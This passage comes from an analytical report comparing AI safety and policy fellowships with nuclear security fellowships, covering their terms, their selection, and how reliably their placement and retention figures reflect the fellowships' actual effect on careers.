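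Horizon places people directly in full-time policy work for up to two years. The SSRC-MacArthur awards of the 1990s also lasted up to two years, but their purpose was to push scholars to change their research.

Horizon chooses its fellows before they find a host, so its staff and the host must both approve a person before a placement begins. This gives the host office some protection against a poor choice. It also means that a high rate of later policy work among people who complete the fellowship is partly a result of their having been selected twice.

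The program is much smaller than MATS. According to the 2026 call, it had more than 85 other fellows and alumni, fewer than MATS planned to train in a single summer. In a group this small, a few departures can noticeably change the retention rate. If ten of 85 people leave policy work, the rate falls by almost 12 percentage points.

Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator for people who want help getting into AI policy but aren't mainly looking for a one- or two-year placement. The latest round runs online from September 2026 to May 2027. Horizon matches each participant with a mentor, helps them apply for jobs and introduces them to hiring managers. Optional training takes up to about five hours a week for the first four to six weeks. After that, most participants should need less than two hours a week, so they can keep a job or continue studying.

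Participants can request up to $100,000. The money can cover an unpaid or low-paid policy job, courses and conferences, or a move to Washington for a particular opportunity. Horizon assesses case by case how much the spending would help the participant's career. The maximum is a poor guide to what a typical participant receives.

Horizon sets no minimum education or work experience, and both students and senior professionals can apply. It asks for a résumé and short answers, then invites some applicants to an interview, a paid work test or a reference check. It can't sponsor visas, so it generally expects participants to already have US work authorization.

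In effect, the Accelerator pays people to look for a route into policy, whereas the fellowship provides one. A good result might be an internship for a student, a full-time job for an engineer or a part-time affiliation for a professor, so a single percentage cannot represent them all well.

### Fellowships run by AI companies

Anthropic's fellowship is four months of full-time research, mentored by its own researchers, and several cohorts start each year. Anthropic may extend a fellowship. It lists an expected weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States, £2,310 in Britain and C$4,300 in Canada. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, in the trade publication Built In, puts the US total at a little over $65,000.

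That is about 2.4 times MATS's weekly rate, although MATS also pays for housing, most weekday meals and travel. RAND pays postdoctoral Stanton fellows $110,000, or about $2,100 a week. A recent doctoral graduate choosing between nuclear research at RAND and AI research at Anthropic would therefore earn much more per week at Anthropic, but only for four months.

Fellows can work in shared offices in Berkeley or London, where mentors visit, or remotely within the three countries. They must already have the right to work there, because Anthropic can't currently sponsor visas. Selection includes a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research. Anthropic says it will take promising technical people regardless of experience.

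Anthropic's fellows mostly use publicly available tools, such as open-source models and public interfaces, according to a mid-2026 listing from the company. Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Each project should lead to a public output, such as a paper, and more than 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort wrote papers. Because the work doesn't depend on Anthropic's internal systems, fellows can continue it at a university or nonprofit afterward.

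Some fellows have stayed at Anthropic instead. According to an earlier Anthropic listing, over 40% of the first cohort went on to work there full time on AI safety. Opportunities for Youth's *Launch Your AI Career with the Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) says that between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received full-time offers. It doesn't name the cohorts or the employers, so Anthropic's narrower claim is more useful.

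When Anthropic hires one of its fellows, it has watched the person work for four months and has probably made a better-informed choice than it could from interviews alone. But a donor who wants to build up independent safety research might see the same hire as a loss to the nonprofits, even if the person keeps doing excellent safety work.

The program is also no longer limited to safety. After a start it considered successful, Anthropic expanded the program to teams across the company, including one on economics and policy. Built In lists five areas: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and society. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and people use it to make models more capable as well as safer. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated aim, which is to "foster AI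 research and engineering talent". Anyone counting Anthropic fellows as recruits to AI safety would first need to know which area they worked in.

In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar program, a pilot safety fellowship for outside researchers that runs for almost 21 weeks, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows have OpenAI mentors and must produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a workspace they share with other fellows. OpenAI gives them credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems.

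OpenAI's announcement of its safety fellowship mentions a monthly stipend but doesn't give the amount. Particle's *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* reports $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, which would match Anthropic's terms. OpenAI says it wants to develop "the next generation of talent" but doesn't mention a route to a job. The first cohort is still at work, so there are no career results yet.

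The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that OpenAI announced the program hours after a *New Yorker* investigation reported that the company had dissolved two teams concerned with the risks of advanced AI. A temporary program for outsiders could not replace permanent staff with access to the company's systems. But OpenAI still has safety researchers, since its safety team took on the MATS applicant described above, whom OpenAI's own fellowship had earlier rejected. One case can't show which decision was better, but it suggests that rejection by a company's program may be weak evidence of whether its researchers would want to work with someone.

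It is unclear whether Google DeepMind runs a comparable safety fellowship of its own in 2026, but its researchers mentor fellows at MATS. MATS says that fellows in the Anthropic stream often find long-term positions at places such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research. MATS is independent of the companies, but it lets them get to know potential employees.

### Two differences from a year-long scholarly fellowship

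The difference in length between the AI and nuclear fellowships is much smaller when most MATS fellows take the extension, and Horizon placements can last longer than a Stanton year. The programs differ most in who can enter and how closely fellows work with possible employers.

Stanton hosts choose people who have a workable plan for nuclear research and a doctorate, or are at least well into one. None of the AI programs described here requires a doctorate, so an able engineer or a new graduate can enter without spending years in a related discipline. This should increase the number of people whose careers a fellowship could change, although the most competitive programs can still fill their places with people who were already heading into the field.

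The AI fellowships also introduce trainees to people who may hire them. Anthropic's fellows work with its researchers, and many MATS mentors come from organizations that recruit for similar work. Horizon places its fellows in policy offices. Among the Stanton hosts, RAND comes closest to this arrangement, since its fellows spend one day a week on research for clients.

Working closely with employers probably helps fellows find jobs, but it also makes the fellowship's contribution harder to identify. A fellow may be hired because they learned new skills or because a manager saw skills they already had. Both could count toward the fellowship's added effect, but only new skills make the person better at the work. A program could improve its results by teaching more if training matters most, while a shorter trial might achieve much of the same at lower cost if the main benefit is being noticed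 by managers.

| | MATS | Horizon Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months more | Up to two years | Four months, with a possible extension | Almost 21 weeks |
| Career stage | Any, from age 18 | Recent graduates to experienced professionals; no policy experience needed | Any; technical promise matters more than experience | Open to varied backgrounds; research ability matters more than credentials |
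| Host | MATS, with mentors from companies, nonprofits, universities and government | A federal agency, congressional office or think tank | Anthropic, in shared offices or remotely | OpenAI, with workspace at Constellation or remotely |
| Training | Mentor, research manager, workshops and a cohort that lives and works together | Shared policy training, help with placement and a network of fellows | Mentoring by Anthropic researchers | Mentoring by OpenAI staff and a cohort of peers |
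| Obligation | Full-time research, a research plan and a final presentation | Full-time work at the host | Full-time research meant to produce a public output | A substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Stated goal | Find and train people to reduce risks from AI | Bring technical expertise into government and start careers in public service | Foster AI research and engineering talent | Support independent safety research and develop new talent |

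## Tracing named nuclear fellows through their later jobs

Researchers can start with the Council on Foreign Relations' *Historical Roster of CFR's Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship*, which covers fellows from 2010–11 to 2024–25 but does not list their later jobs.

### The 26 fellows on the CFR roster

CFR chose 26 fellows over these 15 years, and none for 2018–19 or 2021–22. It chose 13 of them in the first five years, so half have had more than a decade since the fellowship to build a career.

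| Position at the time of the award, as CFR lists it | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 12 |
| Doctoral candidate or predoctoral fellow | 7 |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 4 |
| Research fellow | 2 |
| Deputy director of a government research center | 1 |

Assistant professors are the largest group. They already have the kind of job many doctoral students hope a fellowship will lead to, although they usually still have to publish enough to get tenure.

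The number of fellows who had a faculty job before they started at CFR rises to 13 of 26 if we count Justin Canfil, the fellow for 2023–24. CFR lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, but the 2023 edition of the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, a booklet of fellows' biographies, describes him as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University who would take leave to go to CFR. Both can be right, because he could have changed jobs between the award and the start of the fellowship.

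Ten of the 26 were at Harvard or Georgetown when they won the award, five at each. Harvard has its own nuclear fellowships, and Georgetown is in Washington, close to many of the field's employers. People at either university probably had other ways into nuclear policy, which would raise R0, the share who would have stayed in the field anyway.

### Later jobs of five recent fellows

To trace a fellow, a researcher finds a recent page about the person, preferably from an employer, and notes the job and the date of the page. The researcher then classifies the job as university, think tank, government, foundation or other. Any government service is recorded separately, even if it has ended, because people often serve for a few years and then return to a university. The researcher also compares the person's stated subjects with a definition of the field.

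The table shows the results of this method for five of the six fellows CFR chose for 2020–21 or later. It leaves out the sixth, Brian Muzás of Seton Hall University, and the 20 fellows from earlier years, so it cannot be used to calculate totals for the whole roster.

| Fellow | CFR year | Job just before the fellowship | Later job | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Blankenship | 2020–21 | Assistant professor, Miami | Assistant professor, Miami | US foreign policy and military alliances |
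| J. Andres Gannon | 2022–23 | Postdoctoral fellow, Harvard | Assistant professor, Vanderbilt | Why states acquire the arms they do |
| Justin Canfil | 2023–24 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | New technology, international law and arms control |
| Shuxian Luo | 2024–25 | Assistant professor, Hawai'i | Assistant professor, Hawai'i | Maritime security and Chinese foreign policy |
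| Jonathan Panter | 2024–25 | Doctoral candidate, Columbia | Podcast host and executive editor, War on the Rocks | Defense technology |

Four of the five work at universities and Panter works in the media, which is classed as "other", so none has a main job in government, at a think tank or at a foundation. Two had worked for the government before the fellowship. Panter was a US Navy officer before his doctorate, and Luo had held an appointment at the Naval War College, according to the Stanton Foundation's 2024 booklet. Senior government posts usually go to people later in their careers, so these five are a poor guide to how often the older fellows have served in government.

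Blankenship, Canfil and Luo are at the same universities as before the fellowship. Luo joined the faculty of the University of Hawai'i at Mānoa in the same school year that the university announced her award in *Dr. Shuxian Luo received the Stanton Nuclear Security Fellowship!* A profile of Blankenship in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, still lists him at Miami.

Gannon went straight from CFR to Vanderbilt, but the fellowship probably did not produce that appointment. His curriculum vitae, Vanderbilt University's *J Andrés Gannon*, lists him at CFR from 2022 and at Vanderbilt from the fall of 2023. Lawfare's *J. Andres Gannon*, however, describes him as an incoming assistant professor at Vanderbilt while he was still a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, the position he held when CFR chose him. Vanderbilt had therefore probably hired him before his year at CFR began, which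 the order of his jobs alone does not show.

Panter was the only one of the five still finishing a doctorate, and he has moved furthest from academic nuclear research. *Meet the New Host of Cogs of War* (Evans and Panter, May 2026) introduced him as the host of a podcast on defense technology. The fellowship could have affected his next job more easily than those of the other four fellows because he had no faculty post to return to. His time at CFR may have helped him meet editors, but his naval service and earlier writing also suited him to the job, so it is hard to know how much the year mattered.

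These profiles are not equally current. Luo's University of Hawai'i at Mānoa page lists no dated publications after 2022, two years before her fellowship started. It is reasonable evidence of where she works, but it doesn't show what the fellowship led her to study. Blankenship's profile is undated, so he may have been promoted since.

### Who still works on nuclear questions

None of the five profiles gives nuclear weapons as the person's main subject. Vanderbilt University's *J Andres Gannon* describes research on the political origins of military power, including which capabilities states acquire and why. That could include nuclear weapons, but it covers every other kind too. Georgetown University's *Professor Brian Blankenship* gives his specialty as the politics of military alliances. Alliances matter for proliferation because a state that doubts its ally's protection has more reason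 to want its own bomb, but a scholar of alliances is not necessarily a nuclear specialist.

Justin Canfil of Carnegie Mellon University comes closest, since he lists arms control among his subjects, along with international law and emerging technology. His latest work, *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026), examines how new technologies disrupt the law. Its cases include two kinds of chemical weapon, but the work is not mainly nuclear.

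The retention rate for these five fellows therefore depends almost entirely on how the field is defined. It is zero if the field means nuclear weapons as a main subject, 20% if it includes arms control in general, and 100% if it means international security. Searching each person's publications would measure retention better than reading a short profile, since someone can write regularly about nuclear weapons without mentioning the subject in a biography.

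A researcher would also need to know what fellows studied at the start. When Luo and Panter arrived at CFR in 2024, the Stanton Foundation listed Luo's interests as Chinese foreign policy, maritime security and US–China crises, and Panter's as the Navy's presence abroad, maritime crises and the effect of unmanned systems on escalation. CFR judges applicants on a proposal about nuclear security, so each presumably had a nuclear project for the year. But Panter's move to defense technology is a smaller change than the name of his fellowship suggests, and counting him as a nuclear specialist lost to the field would be misleading.

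Luo and Panter also show how a trace could overstate the benefits of a cohort. They were CFR's two Stanton fellows in 2024–25, but they had already written an article together about China's maritime militia, which appeared in *Military Review* in early 2021. A researcher who overlooked the date might credit the fellowship with creating their working relationship.

### Fellows at the other Stanton hosts

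CFR is only one of the hosts, so its roster may not be typical. The 2015 edition of the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar* has biographies of 15 fellows at six hosts. The biographies date from the fellowship year, so they can be used to check whom the hosts chose, but not where those people are now.

Five of the 15 fellows already had a faculty job or were due to start one. Four held teaching posts: Elizabeth Saunders at George Washington University, Brendan Green at the University of Cincinnati, Andreas Lutsch at Würzburg in Germany, and Mansoor Ahmed at Quaid-i-Azam University in Pakistan. The fifth, Rohan Mukherjee, was a doctoral candidate at Princeton and was due to start as an assistant professor in Singapore the following July.

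The classes of 2015, 2023 and 2024 included 35 people at hosts other than CFR. The class lists have 37 entries for these hosts because Jake Hecla at MIT and Simon Adu at Texas A&M each appear in two classes. Six of the 35, or 17%, had faculty posts during the fellowship, compared with half of the fellows on the CFR roster. CFR seems to have chosen people who were further into academic careers. If a full trace found most CFR fellows in universities, that would not show the same was true of the whole Stanton program.

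Some fellows at other hosts had secure jobs outside universities. In 2024, RAND hosted ElSayed Ghannam, an Egyptian diplomat with twenty years' experience in arms control and regional security. Texas A&M hosted Sylvester Birikorang, who had headed the safeguards department at Ghana's nuclear regulator and also taught at a university. Laura Grego, a physicist, went to MIT on leave from her post as a research director at the Union of Concerned Scientists, according to the Stanton Foundation's *SNSF Bios Oct21 Fellows* (2021). All three already worked in the field, so if any of them is still working on nuclear security in ten years, that will be weak evidence that the fellowship kept them there.

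Government service is just as easy to misread. Amy Nelson, who was at CFR in 2015–16, had previously worked on arms export controls at the State Department. If she later took another government job, she would be returning to government, so it would be wrong to credit the fellowship with introducing her to it. A trace that starts with the fellowship would leave out her earlier job.

The biographies also show that people often move from one fellowship to another. Eliza Gheorghe came to Harvard in 2015 after fellowships in Norway, at Johns Hopkins's center in Bologna and at Cornell. Canfil and Eleanor Atkins were both fellows of the Columbia-Harvard China and the World Program before going to CFR. *CFR Welcomes 2026–27 Class of Visiting Fellows* names Atkins as the new Stanton fellow, with a project that includes China's nuclear-armed submarines.

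When someone has held several fellowships, it is hard to credit any one of them for their later career, but the last one may still have been necessary. Someone whose funding is about to run out may have to leave research if nobody offers another year, so the Stanton money could matter more to them than to an assistant professor with a salary. A job history alone does not show whether a fellow needed the money to stay in research, because it does not record their other offers.

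Jonathan Hunt, a historian, also held two nuclear fellowships and has kept working on the subject since. According to the U.S. Naval War College, where he is now an assistant professor, he was a MacArthur Nuclear Security Fellow at Stanford and a Stanton fellow at RAND. He has also taught at the University of Southampton and the Air War College. He won a grant to study the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

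Hunt now works at the Naval War College, which teaches and does research like a university but belongs to the US Navy. A researcher could classify him by the kind of work he does, as an academic, or by his employer, as a government employee. Either rule is defensible, but the researcher should choose one before looking at the results.

### A list of SSRC-MacArthur awards from 1987

An older list can be used to check the other nuclear program, the Social Science Research Council's Program in International Peace and Security Studies. *People in Political Science* (1987), a news column in the journal *PS*, reports ten awards from the program and names the six recipients who were political scientists.

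The column does not link these awards to MacArthur, so the list needs some confirmation. One of the six is Rodger Payne, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Maryland. A contributor's note for Payne (1995) in the *Journal of Democracy* records that he had held an SSRC–MacArthur Foundation Fellowship in International Peace and Security. The timing also fits, since MacArthur's grant for the council's fellowships dates from 1985.

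The projects also fit the program's rule that fellows should train in something new. Payne was to study methods of historical analysis and then use them to explain why Americans kept returning to the debate over strategic defense. Anne Marie LeGloannec, a French political scientist, was to study military doctrines and technologies as part of a project on the two Germanies. Given all the evidence, the 1987 list very likely belongs to the SSRC-MacArthur program.

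Searching for "MacArthur fellows" would be a poor way to find more names, because it could easily mix people from three different programs. The same column reports that Robert Axelrod of the University of Michigan had won a MacArthur Fellowship, the foundation's separate prize for individuals in any field. Hunt's nuclear fellowship at Stanford also carried the MacArthur name.

Of the six projects, only Payne's and LeGloannec's mention nuclear matters. Gilbert Khadiagala, a Kenyan doctoral candidate at Johns Hopkins, was studying how a group of southern African states cooperated on security. Sergio Aguayo of Mexico wanted to define his country's national security to include nonmilitary threats. The council was therefore funding broad work on security before the Cold War ended, so the range of topics in its 1994 awards was less of a departure than it might seem. Six projects are too few to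 measure the change, especially since the column leaves out the four winners who were not political scientists.

By 1995, Payne was an assistant professor at the University of Louisville and directed the Grawemeyer Award for ideas that improve world order. He had stayed in the program's field, but he was already working toward a doctorate in political science when he won the fellowship, so a university post was a likely next step. His training in historical methods is a better place to look for the fellowship's influence than his job title, which doesn't reflect that training.

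Tracing the other five would take more work. Four of them came from outside the United States, and their later employers may describe them in Italian, French or Spanish. A researcher who searched only in English would find the fellows with American careers more easily and could overstate how many stayed in American universities.

### The selection effect among fellows who already had jobs

The faculty posts on the CFR roster put a rough limit on what the fellowship could have added. Suppose a full trace found all 26 fellows in faculty jobs today, an academic retention rate of 100%. Thirteen of them had such jobs before they started at CFR, and Gannon probably had one waiting. If those 14 would have stayed in academic jobs without the fellowship, R0 is at least 14 out of 26, or 54%. The fellowship could then have added at most 46 percentage points, and that much only if none of the other 12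 could have found a faculty job without it.

The assumption about the 14 may be too strong. Universities deny some assistant professors tenure, and a year of research can help someone finish the book or articles on which that decision depends. The fellowship could also have changed what they wrote about, and a funder who wants more nuclear research might be happy to pay for that even if the professors' jobs would have been the same.

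Promotions need the same care. Lauren Sukin was an assistant professor at the London School of Economics when she became a Stanton fellow at MIT in 2024. Her biography in the Stanton Foundation's booklet for that year already describes her as an incoming associate professor at Oxford, so Oxford had chosen her by the time the booklet came out. A before-and-after comparison would still show a promotion around the time of the fellowship.

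People can also reach senior nuclear posts without being Stanton fellows. In *CFR Welcomes New Stanton Nuclear Security Senior Fellow*, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) announced that it had appointed Erin Dumbacher to a new endowed position in the field. She is not on the Stanton roster, but she had nearly two decades of experience and had held another CFR fellowship. One appointment doesn't show how often this happens, but a former Stanton fellow in a similar post might also have reached it without the Stanton fellowship.

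A fellowship's added effect is easier to find among fellows who change subject. Bárbara Cruvinel Santiago did her physics doctorate on instruments for astronomy. As a Stanton fellow at Stanford in 2023, she studied how to identify civilian research that could have military uses. The fellowship paid for work unlike her earlier research, so it may well have changed her career more than a year at CFR changed an established nuclear scholar's. But the Stanton Foundation notes that she had won an American Physical Society award in 2021 for lobbying Congress on nuclear disarmament. She was already interested in nuclear weapons and might have found another way to work on them.

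## Placement and retention rates reported by the programs

Most people who want to know whether a fellowship works rely on the placement and retention rates its managers publish, because looking up fellows one at a time is slow. In nuclear security, the most detailed rates come from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) Graduate Fellowship Program, which the agency funds and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has run since 2002.

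### The NNSA Graduate Fellowship Program

The program began in 1995 with three fellows, all in nonproliferation. It now gives recent graduates one-year salaried posts across NNSA, including the offices that maintain nuclear weapons, with a few posts at the Departments of State and Commerce. In 2024–25, one fellow reviewed export licenses for technology with both civil and military uses, and another prepared briefings on the production of plutonium cores for weapons.

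The program's broadest claim covers all its alumni. PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration Graduate Fellowship Program 2021–2022 Annual Report* stated that more than 85% of over 650 alumni left the fellowship for positions with ties to national security. The next year's report, *National Nuclear Security Administration Graduate Fellowship Program Annual Report 2022–2023*, gave the same rate for over 700 alumni. The newest figure, in the *National Nuclear Security Administration Graduate Fellowship Program Class of 2024–2025 Annual Report*, is about 85% of more than 800.

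This steady rate is weak evidence about recent classes, because one class has almost no effect on a total of 800 alumni. If 85% of the first 741 alumni went into national security but only 70% of the latest 59 did, the overall rate would still be 84%. Results for individual classes are more informative.

| Class finished | Started | Completed | Became NNSA federal employees | Took any job tied to national security |
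|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 62 | 52 | 44% | 92% |
| June 2024 | 59 | 50 | 32% | 76% or more than 90% |
| June 2025 | 65 | 59 | Not shown separately | About 70% |

For the class of 2023, PNNL gives enough detail to work out the number of people behind each percentage. Of the 52 fellows who completed the program, NNSA hired 23 (44%), and 25 (48%) took other jobs tied to national security, for example with NNSA's contractors or the State Department. In total, 48 of the 52 (92%) took jobs tied to national security.

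The rate falls if the definition is narrower or the denominator includes everyone who started.

| Class of June 2023 | Share of the 52 who completed | Share of the 62 who started |
|---|---|---|
| Any job tied to national security (48 people) | 92% | 77% |
| Federal job at NNSA (23 people) | 44% | 37% |

The same class can therefore have a retention rate of 92% or 37%. The lower figure understates how many still work on nuclear security, because someone who designs safeguards at a national laboratory is still in the field. The figures for everyone who started are also minimums, since some of the ten who left early may have left for jobs in national security.

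The figures for the next class suggest that this does happen. PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration Graduate Fellowship Program Class of 2023–2024 Annual Report* puts the share of fellows who took jobs tied to national security at 76% in one place and at more than 90% in another. The report's chart divides the class into five groups, of which the two largest add up to 76.5% and the third brings the total to 95.5%. Most likely, the 76% covers NNSA, its laboratories and its contractors, while the higher figure also includes employers such as the State Department.

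The chart's percentages also don't fit the 50 fellows who completed the fellowship that year. In a group of 50, each person is two percentage points, so no category could be 3% or 30.5%. The percentages do fit the 59 who started. If PNNL counted all 59 and the higher figure is right, only about three people were outside national security or had unknown jobs, so at least six of the nine who left early must have gone into the field. Fellows may often leave early because they have a permanent job offer, in which case 92% is a fairer figure than 77% for the class of 2023.

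PNNL reported a lower rate for the class of 2025, with about 70% in jobs tied to national security. The other 30% or so had gone elsewhere, including back to a university, or had jobs PNNL did not know about, so some of them could still be in the field. A fellow who starts a doctorate in nuclear engineering counts as "other", even though a doctorate is a normal step toward a career at a weapons laboratory. PNNL had some time to trace people, since the report (Truong and Hess Robinson, 2026) came out in February 2026, about eight months after the fellowships ended.

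PNNL stopped reporting NNSA's own hires separately that year. A reader cannot tell whether the rate fell because NNSA made fewer offers or because more fellows turned them down.

The next reported rate will also be hard to compare with these. According to PNNL (2026), the thirtieth class had 72 fellows and was due to finish in June 2026, taking the total above 850 alumni. It was the first class to include people with only a bachelor's degree. They may be more likely to go on to graduate school, which would lower the reported rate even if they later returned to nuclear work.

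### The Scoville Peace Fellowship

The Scoville Peace Fellowship, which dates from 1987, places fellows with organizations with offices in Washington to do research, public education or advocacy. Scoville's *Impact* reported in mid-2026 that the program had awarded 222 fellowships, to 134 women and 88 men. Four more fellows were due to start by 1 October.

Of the 222 fellows, 129 (58%) have earned a master's degree, a law degree or a doctorate. Including another nine who were studying for a graduate degree brings the share to 62%. The program counts each person once, even if they hold several degrees. The 222 include current fellows, who have had no time to earn a further degree, so the eventual share will probably be higher.

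These counts are clear, but they measure education. A law degree could lead to work on arms control treaties or in criminal law. The program says that many fellows stay with their host organization or work for other nonprofits, government, universities or the media, but it gives no retention rate.

The Scoville Peace Fellowship's *Post Fellowship Careers* lists what nearly 120 former fellows are doing, which gives a rough idea of how varied their later careers are. Only 15 entries, about one in eight, mention nuclear matters, nonproliferation or arms control in the job title, course or employer's name. Those 15 include the executive director of the Arms Control Association and an officer at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The other entries include a hospital doctor, a professor of forestry and the chief political analyst of *The New York Times*.

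The one-in-eight figure can't be treated as Scoville's retention rate, because the program chose which jobs to list and job titles don't always show relevant work. A defense researcher at RAND may spend much of the year on nuclear weapons. The program also describes its field as international peace and security, so an adviser on aid to Gaza is arguably still in it. The list gives a funder interested only in nuclear weapons more reason to ask for a separate count than to conclude that Scoville has failed.

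Scoville can report on whole careers better than a young program can, because its first fellows have had almost forty years to become deans, directors and senior officials. It could publish how many of the 222 fellows on the list work in peace and security five, ten and twenty years after the fellowship, which would be more useful than the number of degrees.

### Horizon's figures and the Founders Pledge assessment

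Horizon claimed in its July 2026 call for applicants, which Binghamton University published, that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. The call doesn't include the number of alumni or the number who left.

Other documents from the Horizon Institute for Public Service suggest roughly how many alumni there were. In a job advertisement for 2026, Horizon said that more than 80 fellows had received full-time placements since 2022 and that it was training 35 more that year. Some of the 80 would still have been in their placements, so there were fewer alumni than that. An earlier Horizon call refers to "dozens" of alumni. If there were 50, a rate of over 90% would mean that at most four had left policy and government.

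The program had placed just over 50 fellows when Founders Pledge assessed it, and everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The later retention figure of over 90% suggests that a few alumni have since left, as one would expect as a program gets older.

Founders Pledge also interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows. All of them felt that the program had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. Their answers are only weak evidence about R0, the share who would have gone into the work anyway, because the interviewees were few, some were still in the fellowship, and an influence on a decision can be anything from a useful introduction to a complete change of career. Founders Pledge said it was too early to evaluate the effect on careers with confidence.

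Horizon began placing fellows in 2022, so even its first alumni have had only a few years in which to leave policy work. It is reasonable to conclude that most fellows find a policy job after the fellowship, but it is too early to conclude that they will spend their careers in policy.

Founders Pledge and the job advertisement both give Horizon's placement rate as 100%, while the July 2026 call gives it as "nearly 100%", so at least one fellow may have failed to find a host. Most fellows receive several offers. But Horizon pays the fellows' salaries and benefits while the host directs their work, so an office can accept a fellow without finding a salary in its own budget. The placement rate therefore shows that offices want fellows when Horizon pays them. Getting a job after the fellowship is a harder test of demand if the employer has to pay the salary.

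### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

The headline figures are over 90% for Horizon, 85% for the NNSA program and 58% for Scoville. They can't be used to rank the programs because each measures something different.

| Program | Outcome counted | People counted | Time of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA Graduate Fellowship Program, about 85% | A job tied to national security | More than 800 alumni since 1995 | On leaving the fellowship |
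| Scoville Peace Fellowship, 58% | A graduate degree in any subject | 222 current and former fellows since 1987 | Mid-2026, up to 39 years after the award |
| Horizon Fellowship, over 90% | A full-time policy or government role | Alumni, number not given | After the fellowship, date not given |

The programs' outcome categories differ greatly in breadth. The NNSA program's category, "tied to national security," covers far more than nuclear security. The prominent alumni PNNL names include the chief data officer of US Central Command and a former fellow who won an award for cybersecurity work. Jobs at nuclear employers can also be outside the nuclear field. Another former fellow, for example, is chief operating officer of a quantum science center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Horizon's category is broader still and covers all of policy and government.

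When a program measures placement can matter as much as how it defines placement. PNNL counts the first job after the fellowship. Suppose, hypothetically, that 85 of 100 fellows take a first job in the field and that 5% of those remaining leave each year. After ten years, about 51 would still be in the field. The program could accurately report either 85% or 51%, but a young program can report only a figure close to 85%.

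PNNL sometimes blurs this difference. In the text of its report on the class of 2024, it says that about 85% of alumni left the fellowship for national security positions. In a graphic in the same report, it describes about 85% of alumni as employed in national security, which sounds like a count of where they work now. That would be a much stronger claim, because it would include people who finished in the 1990s. The matching numbers suggest that PNNL used the exit figure for both.

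None of the three programs publishes an estimate of R0 alongside its rate.

### Programs that can hire their own fellows

The agency that pays for the NNSA fellowship also has jobs to fill, which gives the program an advantage that has little to do with training. PNNL asks NNSA's offices each year what kind of fellows they need. For the class of 2025, staff at NNSA and the two other departments interviewed 198 of the 333 applicants in more than 500 interviews, so many applicants spoke to several offices. PNNL also handles the fellows' applications for security clearances.

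By the end of the year, the office has seen the fellow do the job. If it has a vacancy, it can hire someone who already knows the work and has been through the clearance process. At a career fair in January, halfway through the fellowship, fellows can also meet more than 20 employers, including other federal agencies, NNSA's contractors, national laboratories and nonprofits.

A foundation can pay for training and introduce fellows to employers, but it cannot create a State Department post or persuade a university to hire another deterrence specialist. After a Stanton fellow's twelve months end, their next job depends on an employer that did not help fund the fellowship. Scoville's hosts can hire their fellows, but many of the 41 organizations that have hosted one no longer exist or have closed their Washington offices. Horizon places fellows in government offices that might keep them, but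 it has no authority over those offices' vacancies.

In the class of 2023, 44% of fellows became NNSA employees, a share that reflects the agency's need for staff as well as the quality of the program. The share fell to 32% the next year, even though the number of applicants had risen from 201 to 237, so weaker recruitment is unlikely to explain the fall. Fewer suitable vacancies or better offers from the laboratories and contractors could have caused it.

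NNSA would also have filled many of its vacancies without the fellowship, so the 23 hires in 2023 probably added far fewer than 23 people to nuclear security. The program could still have helped the agency a good deal, because a year in the office gives it time to train fellows and see whether they are good at the job.

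## What alumni surveys found

The rates that programs report show where fellows went but not how the fellowship helped them get there, which fellows can explain in alumni surveys. A detailed survey in the peace and security field covers senior fellows of the U.S. Institute of Peace, and MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and 2025.

### The U.S. Institute of Peace fellows

Congress created the United States Institute of Peace in 1984 to help prevent and resolve violent conflicts abroad. Its Jennings Randolph Senior Fellowship brought scholars, policymakers and journalists to Washington, usually for ten months, to work on their own research projects. The program's first formal evaluation was the National Research Council's *Assessing the United States Institute of Peace Jennings Randolph Senior Fellowship* (2008), which its committee called preliminary. The council was part of the National Academies,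 which advise the US government on science. It disclosed that the institute had paid for the review.

Like the SSRC-MacArthur fellowships, this program covered a broad range of topics beyond nuclear security. Conflict prevention, management and resolution was the most common topic, and arms control and deterrence was one of the 29 categories the institute used to classify projects. The fellows were more senior than those in the SSRC-MacArthur program, and the institute tried to match what each had earned the year before, up to $80,000 for ten months.

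The *Overview*, the first chapter of the National Academies' review, reports that 246 people had held the fellowship by 2007 and that the institute knew 24 of them had died. The institute had working email addresses for 184 of the other 222. The committee wrote to all 184 and received 116 replies, a response rate of 63% among those it contacted and 52% among all 222 fellows not known to have died.

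The earliest fellows were the hardest to reach. Respondents who gave their fellowship year account for 14 of the 50 fellowships awarded from 1987 to 1991 (28%) and 31 of the 55 awarded from 2003 to 2007 (56%). The survey therefore provides the least information about the fellows with the longest careers since the fellowship.

A National Academies committee asked former fellows whether they still worked on the subject of their fellowship project, in research or otherwise. Of the 115 who answered, 112 (97%) said yes, according to *Views of Former Fellows*. The other three chose "not applicable", and the committee presumed they had retired. It warned that fellows it could not reach might be less likely to have stayed in their area. The true rate would be about 50% if none of the 106 who did not reply had stayed, and about 98% if all of them had.

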